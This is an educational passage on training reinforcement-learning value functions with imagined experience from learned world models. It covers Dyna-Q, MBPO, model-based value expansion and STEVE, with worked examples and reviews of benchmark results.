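# Training value functions on imagined experience from a learned world model

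## Rewards, values and learned world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that earn a high total of numerical reward. Most such agents keep a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead from a given situation. An agent can train this function on its real experience. It can also learn a model of its environment first, then train the function on experience the model generates, which researchers call imagined experience. Imagined experience is useful because real experience is often much harder to obtain. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out that even relatively simple tasks can require millions of steps of data collection. But the rewards in an imagined sequence don't come from the environment, which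 raises the question of how a value function trained on them can stay accurate about real rewards.

### Rewards, returns and values

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$ from the environment. In an experiment by Haarnoja and colleagues with Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, the state combined the current and the past five observations and actions. Each action specified how far each leg should swing and extend. The reward rose with forward speed, which the experimenters estimated by motion capture, and fell with large accelerations, large pitch angles and front legs that reached under the body. This is a real reward, meaning one that the environment delivers rather than one that a model predicts.

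A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either one action or a probability for every possible action. Following a policy from time $t$ onwards produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward matters. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to a return of 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

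The value function comes in two forms. The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$. An agent with $Q$ can pick the action with the highest $Q$-value, but an agent with only $V$ needs a model to work out where each action leads.

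Both functions obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation. For the state-value function it reads

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s') \,\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the actions that $\pi$ chooses and the next states that the environment produces. The value of a state equals the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain, $V^\pi$ is the only solution of this equation, and an algorithm can find it by starting from an arbitrary guess and applying the right-hand side to every state again and again. The guess needs one fixed point of reference: a state that ends the episode must have the value zero.

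That calculation uses the rewards and the transition probabilities. If a learned approximation replaces one or both, the equation still has a unique solution and the repeated sweeps still converge to it, but the solution is the value function of the approximate world. Convergence is therefore no evidence that a critic trained in a learned model has the right values.

### Bootstrapping

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can learn from samples instead. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the one-step temporal-difference update moves the estimate $V(s)$ a little towards a target:

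$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,\right].$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the estimate moves. The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ contains the function's own estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

Suppose states A and B have current estimates $V(A) = 5$ and $V(B) = 10$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The agent moves from A to B and receives a reward of 1. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, the error is $10 - 5 = 5$, and $V(A)$ rises to 5.5.

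Nine of the ten points in that target came from the estimate for B, and only one came from the environment. If B is really worth 4, the target should have been 4.6, and $V(A)$ should have fallen to 4.96 instead of rising. The agent cannot detect this error from the update at A. The error disappears only when the agent updates $V(B)$ from what follows B and then updates $V(A)$ again. Real rewards and true episode endings anchor the whole chain of estimates, but only through repeated updates.

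An alternative, the Monte Carlo method, waits until the episode ends and uses the full observed return as the target. According to Gammelli and colleagues, Monte Carlo targets are unbiased but noisy, and bootstrapping lowers the variance but introduces some bias. Other targets fall between the two by adding up several rewards before bootstrapping. The lambda-return, which matters for the Dreamer family of agents, is a weighted average of such targets. An imagined rollout is a sequence of states, actions and rewards that a model generates without any action in the environment. Bootstrapping allows the rollout to stop after a few steps, because the value estimate at its last state stands in for all later rewards.

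### Actor, critic and the origin of the data

When the possible actions are continuous, as with the joints of a robot, the agent cannot evaluate $Q$ for every action and pick the best. Instead, it usually trains a second neural network, the actor, to produce good actions. The learned value function used to train the actor is called the critic. In principle, the agent could fully train the critic for the current policy, improve the policy, and repeat. Haarnoja and colleagues note that running either step to convergence is impractical for large problems, so the two networks are trained together. Each change to the actor therefore changes the policy whose value the critic is estimating.

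Algorithms differ in which data they can learn from. On-policy methods learn from actions chosen by the current policy, so they need new samples for nearly every update. Off-policy methods can learn from actions chosen by another policy, such as an earlier version of the actor or a human demonstrator. They store real transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. This reduces the amount of experience they need, but off-policy learning with large neural networks is harder to keep stable.

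Starting from a stored state, a learned model can generate what would follow if the current policy chose the actions. This provides on-policy actions without taking any more steps in the real environment. Their usefulness depends on how accurately the model predicts their consequences.

An online agent keeps acting in the environment and adding to its buffer, while an offline agent has only a fixed dataset. Fu (2020), in *D4RL*, presents offline learning as a way to exploit large collections of past data, much as supervised learning does. An online agent that overestimates an action's value will sooner or later try it and receive a lower reward than it predicted, but an offline agent can't test its estimates this way.

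### Soft Actor-Critic and the test suites

The usual model-free yardstick in this literature, meaning an algorithm that uses no learned model of the environment, is Soft Actor-Critic, or SAC. It trains its actor to maximise reward and entropy together, where entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. For a stored transition, its critic learns towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \left[\, \min_{i=1,2} \bar{Q}_i(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s') \,\right].$$

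Here the current policy draws the next action $a'$, and $\alpha$ is a temperature that weighs entropy against reward (not the step size of the earlier update). The bars mark copies of two separately trained critics that change slowly to keep the target steady. Taking the smaller of the two estimates counters a positive bias that arises when an actor improves itself against an imperfect critic. This overestimation is a problem even without a world model. SAC's values include the entropy term as well as reward, so a comparison with observed returns has to account for it.

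*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reported better results than DDPG, an off-policy method, and PPO, an on-policy one. A later version by Haarnoja and colleagues adjusts the temperature automatically, because a poor manual setting could drastically degrade performance. Over five random seeds per task, it matched competing methods on the easier tasks and beat them by a wide margin on the harder ones. It also taught a Minitaur robot to walk in 160,000 steps, or about two hours of real time. SAC's developers ran these comparisons themselves. SAC is a useful baseline for studying imagined rewards because every reward in its critic's targets comes from the replay buffer and was actually returned by the environment.

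Most of the experiments use simulated robots. MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", is the physics engine underneath, and *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) notes that its makers originally built it for model-based control. Two collections of tasks give researchers access to it:

- OpenAI Gym, which *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced as a general toolkit for reinforcement learning research, includes a set of MuJoCo locomotion tasks whose scores run on different scales. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the maintained successor.
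- The DeepMind Control Suite, the subject of *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), covers continuous control only and standardises the tasks, so that every score falls between 0 and 1,000.

D4RL, a set of fixed datasets with an evaluation protocol, is the common benchmark for offline learning. Its locomotion part uses the Gym tasks Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and each dataset's name indicates the quality of the behaviour in it. "Medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of expert and suboptimal data, as *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains. High scores on these datasets deserve some caution. *D5RL* (2024), which proposes a replacement, argues that performance on the most widely used offline datasets is increasingly saturated and that these datasets may not reflect realistic tasks.

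### What a world model predicts

A world model is a learned predictor of what the environment will do. Given a state and an action, it outputs a next state, and usually also a reward and the probability that the episode continues. The reward predictor and the continuation predictor produce these last two outputs.

Fitting a model is ordinary supervised learning. The agent runs some policy, records the transitions, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until its predictions match the record. Gammelli and colleagues give the squared error between the predicted and the actual next state as a typical loss. With a similar term for the reward it becomes

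$$\min_\theta \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \left\lVert \hat{s}_\theta(s,a) - s' \right\rVert^2 + \left( \hat{r}_\theta(s,a) - r \right)^2 .$$

The hats mark predictions. Designers sometimes know the reward function and apply it to the predicted states, which leaves only the first term. The loss does not include values, so it penalises equal errors equally, whether they occur in a state that decides the whole return or one that hardly matters. It also does not constrain predictions for states and actions missing from the record, where the model can only extrapolate.

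### Two routes from real reward to critic

With a world model in place, a reward that the environment has paid can influence the critic in two ways. On the direct route, the agent takes a real transition and uses its reward in the target:

$$y_{\text{real}} = r + \gamma V(s').$$

On the indirect route, the real reward serves as a training label for the reward predictor, and the critic then learns from what the predictor outputs:

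$$y_{\text{imagined}} = \hat{r}(s,a) + \gamma V(\hat{s}').$$

Dyna-Q, an early algorithm that combines value learning with a learned model, updates its action values from the observed reward after each real step, refits the model on the same transition, and then makes further value updates on transitions the model generates. Dreamer-type agents train the critic mostly or entirely on imagined rollouts. The less they train it on real transitions, the more its value estimates depend on the reward predictor.

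The indirect route lets a reward that the agent received once inform thousands of imagined updates, including updates for actions that the current policy prefers and the old one never took. Its weakness is that the critic learns from the predicted reward, which can be wrong. In the earlier example with states A and B, if $V(B)$ stays at 10 and the predictor outputs 3 for the step whose real reward is 1, the real target for A is 10 and the imagined target is 12. If the agent makes ten imagined updates for every real one, $V(A)$ settles near 11.8, so the direct route corrects less than a tenth of the error. With imagined updates alone, $V(A)$ settles at 12. More imagined updates do not help, because each repeats the same wrong reward. Reducing the error requires a better predictor or more weight on the real transitions.

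The actor makes the problem worse because it shifts towards whatever the critic rates highly. Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimisation will naturally exploit model errors that lead to high predicted performance, a failure known as model exploitation. Online training partly corrects these errors. The agent goes from A to B more often and receives a reward of 1 each time, and training on these new transitions lowers the predicted reward from 3. Offline, there are no new transitions to correct what the predictor has extrapolated from the dataset, and the actor continues to train against it.

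## Dyna: updating values with simulated transitions

Dyna-Q is the simplest algorithm that trains a value function on both real and predicted rewards. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, built it on Q-learning, which Chris Watkins had recently proposed. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. Its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent does next. Q-learning is therefore off-policy and can learn from old or simulated transitions as well as new ones.

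### The algorithm, line by line

Each round of Dyna-Q, as Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes it, combines one real step with several simulated ones:

1. In the current state $s$, the agent chooses an action $a$, normally the one with the highest $Q(s,a)$.
2. It takes the action in the environment and observes the real reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
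3. It updates the value of what it just did: $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$.
4. It updates the model, so that the model's prediction for $(s,a)$ moves towards $(r, s')$. If the model is a table and the environment is deterministic, the agent simply writes down the outcome.
5. It repeats the following $N$ times: pick a state and an action, ask the model for a reward $\hat{r}$ and a next state $\hat{s}'$, and apply the update of line 3 to them.

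Sutton calls line 5 planning, although the agent never looks more than one step ahead. Each update passes value back one step, and enough updates produce the same result as a deep search. With $N = 0$ the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. Increasing $N$ requires more computation but no more real experience.

In this example, an agent can only walk along a corridor from A to B to C and then to the goal. It receives a reward of 1 on entering the goal and 0 on every other step. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 1, and all values start at zero. Each state has only one action, so one value per state is enough.

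| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real step from A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real step from B to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real step from C to the goal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Planning update at B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Planning update at A | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After one real episode, only the last action has a nonzero value. The agent's updates at A and B changed nothing because the estimates for the states that followed were still zero. Two planning updates then give B and A their correct values. Without planning, B would get its correct value in the second episode and A in the third, so the value of A would be correct only after the seventh real step instead of the third.

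The order of the updates matters, because a planning update at A before the one at B would have left A's value at zero. If the agent picks among its three stored transitions at random, it needs six planning updates on average to draw B and then, later, A.

Planning spreads a wrong reward as efficiently as a correct one. If the model predicted a reward of 2 for entering the goal, planning updates at C, B and A would produce values of 2, 1.8 and 1.62. A once-correct prediction can also become wrong when the environment changes. If the goal stops giving a reward, planning updates keep reproducing the old values until the agent enters the goal again. That visit replaces the stored reward with 0, and planning can then lower all three values without any more real steps.

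### Sutton's mazes

Sutton measured the benefit of planning by running Dyna-AHC in a 6-by-9 maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Dyna-AHC is related to Dyna-Q but keeps a policy and a state-value function in separate tables, much like a modern actor and critic. He compared 0, 10 and 100 simulated steps per real step, averaging each setting over 100 runs. With 100 simulated steps, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal. Halfway through the second trip, the agent with planning had already worked out good moves for a large part of the maze, while the agent without planning had learned only the final move, as in the corridor.

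In two further experiments, Sutton changed the maze after the agent had learned it, so that its model was out of date. All agents now took 10 simulated steps per real one. In the first, he left a short path open for 1,000 steps, then blocked it and opened a longer one. Dyna-AHC received almost no reward from then on. Dyna-Q reliably found the new path, but only after about 800 steps. Part of the difference may be because Dyna-AHC drew its simulated actions from its own policy, while Dyna-Q drew them at random.

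In the second experiment, the agents learned a long path over 3,000 steps, and Sutton then opened a shortcut without closing the old route. Plain Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Its model was now too pessimistic about a place the agent had no reason to visit, so no real transitions corrected it. When a path is blocked instead, the model is too optimistic, and the agent discovers the error by walking into the barrier.

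A variant called Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut. It adds a bonus of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ to the reward in each update, where $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state in the real environment. Planning carries the bonus backwards like any other reward, so the agent will cross the maze to check an old prediction. As a result, its values estimate the bonus as well as real reward. During the first 3,000 steps, Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate than it could have because it kept leaving the best known path. Sutton expected it to fall behind plain Dyna-Q in a maze that never changes.

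Sutton acknowledged the limits of these tests. The mazes were small enough to represent with tables, the agent always knew its exact location, and it chose at random which transitions to simulate. His 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, nevertheless presents Dyna as a general architecture that works with any method of learning from examples and with world models that are often incorrect.

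### Simulation compared with replay

The corridor agent didn't need a model. If it had stored its three real transitions in a replay buffer and updated B and A from those, it would have reached the same values of 0.9 and 0.81. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) generalize this point. If a model fits the stored transitions perfectly and the agent queries it only about those transitions, it produces the same updates as replay. A neural network usually fits them imperfectly, so when used this way it should do no better than replaying the data it learned from, and it takes more computation.

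For value functions that are linear in their inputs, fitting a linear model to the data and solving it completely gives the same values as applying a least-squares method directly to the data. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that this equivalence doesn't extend straightforwardly to neural networks, or to agents whose policy changes as they learn, so they ran experiments.

Van Hasselt and colleagues' main comparison used 26 Atari games. SimPLe, a model-based agent, was known for learning these games from about 100,000 interactions, or two hours of play, and had compared well with Rainbow DQN, a Q-learning agent with a replay buffer. But Rainbow's settings were meant for 50 million interactions. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted it to this smaller number of interactions by making it learn after every interaction instead of every fourth, start replaying after 1,600 interactions instead of 20,000,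 and add up 20 rewards before bootstrapping instead of 3. The adapted agent matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions, finished with a median roughly 25% higher, and did better in 17 games. It used 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated ones.

This test compared two agents fairly on equal data, but it compared replay with simulation less well because the agents also differed in how they learned from a transition. It shows that a model can appear to give an advantage because the baseline makes too little use of its own data.

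Van Hasselt and colleagues also found a way in which Dyna can fail completely. Suppose a value function has a single weight $w$ and gives state 1 the value $w$ and state 2 the value $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If the agent only ever updates state 1, and the model always predicts a move to state 2, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ each update changes the weight by

$$\alpha \left( 0.99 \times 2w - w \right) = 0.98\,\alpha w .$$

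The weight grows without limit because every update raises the value of state 2 through the shared weight, and no update at state 2 brings it back down. Uniform replay of whole episodes avoids this for linear value functions, because the agent then updates the same states whose values it uses in its targets. A learned model can break that match by predicting states that the buffer rarely or never contains. Because the divergence comes from this mismatch, it can occur even when the model matches the true dynamics exactly. Van Hasselt and colleagues add that it need not occur in practice, and SimPLe was stable enough to learn.

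They see more promise in uses of a model that replay can't replace. An agent can search forward from its current state to choose its next action, without training its values on the imagined steps. In a grid world of four rooms, deeper forward search shortened the agent's paths. If the search relies on a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent walks there and collects the real transition that corrects the model. An agent can also use a predecessor model, which predicts what came before a state.

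### Model-Based Policy Optimization

A replay buffer also can't supply the outcome of an action the agent never tried in a stored state. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) designed Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) around such outcomes. MBPO keeps Dyna's loop but replaces the tables with neural networks, so it can control simulated robots whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously.

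MBPO's model is an ensemble of seven networks. Each takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward. The variance covers noise in the outcomes. The networks train on different random resamples of the data, and their disagreement reflects uncertainty due to scarce data. MBPO picks one network at random for each simulated step, so a single rollout can use several networks.

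MBPO trains in epochs, most of them 1,000 real steps long. It starts each epoch by fitting the ensemble to all real transitions so far. After each real step, it draws 400 states at random from the replay buffer and runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from each. Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts because they branch off from real states the agent visited. Dyna is the special case $k = 1$. The simulated transitions go into a separate buffer, and Soft Actor-Critic then makes between 20 and 40 updates on them per real step.

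MBPO's published pseudocode trains the actor and critic on model data alone. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) reimplements MBPO with batches of 256 transitions, of which 95% are synthetic and about 13 are real. In the earlier example of states A and B, where the real target was 10 and the imagined one 12, the critic's estimate would settle near 11.9 with this mix. The accuracy of MBPO's critic therefore depends almost entirely on the model.

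### The argument for short rollouts

Janner and colleagues justify the branching with a bound on how far the real return of a policy, $\eta[\pi]$, can fall short of its return under the branched scheme, $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$. In simplified form it reads

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - \frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \left[\, k\,\epsilon_{m'} + \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi \right].$$

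Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the current policy. As rollouts get longer, the term with $\epsilon_{m'}$ grows because every simulated step adds model error, while the term with $\epsilon_\pi$ shrinks because more of the experience comes from the current policy.

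It follows that lengthening a rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps improves the bound only while

$$\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'} .$$

Even the first simulated step helps only if the model's error, $\epsilon_{m'}$, is smaller than the change in the policy, $\epsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_{m'} = 0.08$, the best rollout length is 23 steps. If the model's error rises above 0.1, the best length is zero.

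Whether the condition ever holds is an empirical question. An agent can measure its model's error $\epsilon_m$ on the data it has, but not directly on the states a new policy will visit. In the worst case, the error there could be as large as $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$. That is always more than $\epsilon_\pi$, so on this assumption the best rollout length is zero and the agent should never use its model. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grew as a policy moved away from the training data. It grew more slowly when the model had more data, which makes a small $\epsilon_{m'}$ plausible.

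The bound supports short rollouts in principle but is too loose to determine their length. In the example with 23 steps, the penalty is about 1,955 times $r_{\max}$, but no policy can earn a return of more than 100 times $r_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees nothing. Janner and colleagues set the lengths by hand for each task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they increased the length from 1 to 15 steps during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit in a separate test.

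### Results in Gym

In 2019, Janner and colleagues ran MBPO five times on each of several MuJoCo tasks. They used the full task length of 1,000 steps, while some earlier model-based work had used shortened versions. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 steps to reach the score that Soft Actor-Critic reached after 3 million. It needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of simulated time on Hopper and 40 on Walker2d. Its final scores were close to those of the best model-free methods.

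Janner and colleagues also ran a control relevant to van Hasselt and colleagues' argument for replay. On Hopper, they gave Soft Actor-Critic as many updates per real step as MBPO but no model data. The extra updates sped up its learning only marginally. The learner was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the simulated transitions. This result covers only one task, and it doesn't contradict the argument for replay, since MBPO uses its model to simulate new actions as well as stored ones.

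### The same algorithm in the DeepMind Control Suite

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared MBPO with Soft Actor-Critic on six Gym tasks and fifteen DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with six random seeds per task. They used one-step rollouts and the same settings throughout, and many of the simulated robots in the two suites are similar. In Gym, MBPO consistently beat Soft Actor-Critic, as Janner and colleagues had reported. In the Control Suite, MBPO did no better than a random policy in seven of the fifteen tasks, according to Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025); the count is six in the text of the first paper. Soft Actor-Critic, which differs from MBPO only in having no synthetic data, learned in these tasks.

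The first paper's conclusion goes further, claiming that synthetic data reduced sample efficiency in all fifteen tasks. That overstates the results, which include tasks where MBPO matched Soft Actor-Critic. The evidence that MBPO failed completely on some tasks is stronger. On two of these, hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied the share of synthetic data in each batch, and scores fell as the share rose. They also tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs, and none worked consistently.

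The model was clearly part of the problem. Its error, relative to the size of what it had to predict, fell well below 25% in all six Gym tasks. Even on transitions from the training data, it stayed above 25% in the failing Control Suite tasks that were measured, and above 100% in the hopper tasks. The critic's values were also wrong, either far too low or close to zero in some tasks and too high in the quadruped tasks.

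To test how much the model's errors mattered, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the model with the simulator, so every imagined reward was correct. In the six tasks they tried, MBPO now learned even where it had failed completely, and its critic underestimated values much less. Yet in four of the six, it still didn't consistently learn faster than Soft Actor-Critic, although it had shown that advantage in Gym.

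Part of the remaining gap came from plasticity loss, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new after long training. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil reset the actor and critic every 20,000 steps, MBPO overtook Soft Actor-Critic trained without resets on both quadruped tasks. But the same resets also improved Soft Actor-Critic, which then performed much better than MBPO on most tasks.

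A second algorithm, Aligned Latent Models, also succeeded in Gym and failed in the Control Suite. It uses imagined rollouts to train only its policy, so a critic that learns from synthetic rewards can't fully explain its failure. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil do not apply their conclusion to every descendant of Dyna, and they cite DreamerV3 as one that performs very well in the Control Suite.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil at first called the gap fundamental and doubted that modern techniques could close it. They now trace most of the failures to the way MBPO trains its model, and a repaired version beat Soft Actor-Critic in five of the seven tasks.

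## Value expansion: a few imagined steps inside the critic's target

Dyna and MBPO use a model to generate extra transitions, and the agent learns from each with an ordinary one-step target. Value expansion instead uses the model to compute the target. The agent takes a real transition from its replay buffer, imagines the next few steps under its current policy, and adds up the rewards along the way before it bootstraps.

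### The H-step target

For a rollout of $H$ imagined steps from a state $s_0$, the expanded value estimate is

$$V_H(s_0) = \hat{r}_0 + \gamma \hat{r}_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} \hat{r}_{H-1} + \gamma^H V(\hat{s}_H),$$

where $\hat{s}_H$ is the last imagined state and $V$ is the critic. For a stored transition $(s, a, r, s')$, the critic's target becomes $r + \gamma V_H(s')$. The first reward in this target is real and the next $H$ are imagined. With $H = 0$, the model drops out and the usual one-step target remains.

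A longer rollout gives the critic's estimate less weight. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the critic overestimates every state by 10. After five accurate steps, the expanded estimate is too high by $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$. But the model predicts each state from its own previous prediction, so its errors tend to grow with depth. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that errors accumulated over the whole imagined trajectory can bias the target. In the table below, the first imagined reward is correct, the second is too high by 0.2, the third by 0.4, and so on.

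| Imagined steps $H$ | Error from the critic | Error from imagined rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 12.2 |

One more step reduces the total error only if the error in its reward is smaller than $(1-\gamma)$ times the critic's error. That limit is 1 in this example. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it would be 0.1, because the discount would shrink the critic's error much more slowly, from 10 to only 9.5 after five steps.

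The example assumes that both errors have the same sign and that the critic is equally wrong everywhere. In practice, the critic may be much less accurate at the end of an imagined rollout than on the states in the buffer.

### Model-based value expansion

Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built the H-step target into DDPG, an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action for each state. Their algorithm, MVE, repeats these steps:

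1. The agent acts in the environment with some exploration and stores the real transitions.
2. It fits a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. It draws real transitions from the buffer and updates the actor on them, as in DDPG.
4. From the end of each real transition, it runs a slowly changing copy of the actor in the model for $H$ steps and computes the rewards.
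5. It updates the critic on the real transition and on the imagined ones that follow. All targets bootstrap from the last state of the rollout, so with $H = 3$ the real transition gets a three-step expansion, the first imagined transition a two-step expansion and the next a one-step expansion.
6. It discards the imagined states, because the policy will soon have changed.

MVE learns only the dynamics. Feinberg and colleagues gave it the true reward function and the true rule for when episodes end, and added position coordinates to the observations so that it could calculate the reward from them. An imagined reward can still be wrong if the imagined state is wrong. For example, if the reward equals forward speed in metres per second and the model predicts a speed of 2.5 instead of 2, the calculated reward will be 2.5 instead of 2, even though the formula is correct.

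Step 5 trains the critic on imagined states because, even with a nearly perfect model, the expanded estimate depends on the critic's accuracy where the rollouts end. The estimate's mean squared error is then roughly $\gamma^{2H}$ times the critic's mean squared error on those end states. By Feinberg and colleagues' analysis, the target therefore improves if the model's error is small and the critic is at least as accurate on the states where the rollouts end as on the states where they start.

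Feinberg and colleagues found that the condition on the critic rarely holds when the starting states come from an exploratory policy. A critic trained only on the buffer has learned from states that older, noisier policies visited, but the target uses its value for a state that the current policy reaches. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$ imagined steps, the target scales the critic's mean squared error by $\gamma^{2H} = 0.82$. Even with a perfect model, the benefit disappears if that error is 22% higher on the end states than on the starting states. Also training the critic at every earlier depth of the rollout, which they call the TD-k trick, makes its training states more like the states where the target uses it.

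They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the simulator itself in place of the learned model. With the TD-k trick, longer rollouts improved learning, but with diminishing gains. Without it, rollouts beyond a certain length made performance worse. The simulator made no errors, so the harm came from the critic's values on unfamiliar states.

Feinberg and colleagues tested MVE with learned dynamics on three MuJoCo tasks, running four seeds on each. They used $H = 10$ on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but only $H = 3$ on Walker2d, where the same kind of network modeled the dynamics poorly. MVE learned faster than DDPG and faster than MVE without the TD-k trick, though its advantage over DDPG was smaller on Walker2d. It also beat a Dyna-like method that stored imagined transitions in a separate buffer. Feinberg and colleagues suspected that the stored transitions became outdated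 as the policy changed.

Four years later, Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) observed in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* that this ranking no longer held in practice, as Dyna-style algorithms with simple one-step targets were outperforming value expansion.

### Weighting horizons by their uncertainty

MVE requires choosing $H$ for each task, and it then uses the same $H$ in familiar and unfamiliar states. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) introduced STEVE, which instead computes a separate target for every horizon from 0 to $H$ and averages them, giving more weight to targets with less uncertainty.

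STEVE learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts the reward, and another that predicts the probability that a state ends the episode. The target multiplies each later reward by the predicted probability that the episode is still running.

To measure uncertainty, STEVE trains four copies each of the dynamics model, the reward predictor and the critic. Every horizon that uses the model then has $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ versions of its target, one for each combination. STEVE takes their mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each horizon $i$ and forms the target

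$$y = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose that for one transition the target with no imagined steps has a mean of 20 and a variance of 16, and the target with three imagined steps has a mean of 12 and a variance of 4. The inverse variances are 1/16 and 1/4, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the combined target is $0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 12 = 13.6$. For another transition, the rollout might enter states where the models disagree, which raises the variance of the three-step target to 64. If the other values are unchanged, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined target is 18.4.

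These weights would minimise the squared error if the targets were unbiased and independent, but they are neither. In the example, if the true value is 20 and all the models have the same error, their estimates will cluster near 12, and STEVE will give that wrong value most of the weight. Buckman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they could not find a reliable way to estimate the bias.

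Buckman and colleagues first tested STEVE on a chain of 101 states with a single available action, a reward of −1 per step and a reward of 100 at the end. With a perfect model, MVE and STEVE both learned the values from about a fifth as many samples as one-step learning needed. The chain has no discounting, so the discount cannot shrink the critic's error, and the gain comes from carrying the final reward back several states in one update. They then made the model jump to a random state 10% of the time. MVE's values diverged, while STEVE's converged to the correct ones about twice as fast as one-step learning.

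Buckman and colleagues built STEVE on DDPG and tested it on simulated robots, running each experiment four times. It matched or beat both DDPG and MVE on every task. On several of the hardest, including Humanoid and an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, it was the only algorithm to learn much within 5 million frames. They also tested versions that kept the ensembles but used equal weights, or weights that fell at a fixed rate with the horizon. These learned quickly at first, but plain DDPG later overtook them. They conclude that the gains come from the uncertainty weighting, though they ran each of these comparisons only twice.

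The weights STEVE assigned complicate this conclusion. On most tasks, about half the weight went to targets with at least one imagined step. On Humanoid, STEVE stopped using the model almost immediately, yet this was one of the tasks where STEVE helped most. Buckman and colleagues describe no test of DDPG with an ensemble of critics but no model, so part of the gain may come from averaging several critics.

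### Replacing the model with the simulator

MVE's short horizon on Walker2d and STEVE's variance weights both rest on the assumption that model error is the main obstacle to longer rollouts. Palenicek and colleagues tested this assumption in three papers by replacing the learned model with the environment's own simulator, so that imagined rollouts contained no model error at any length. This requires running the simulator inside every critic update, which had only recently become practical with physics simulators that run on graphics processors.

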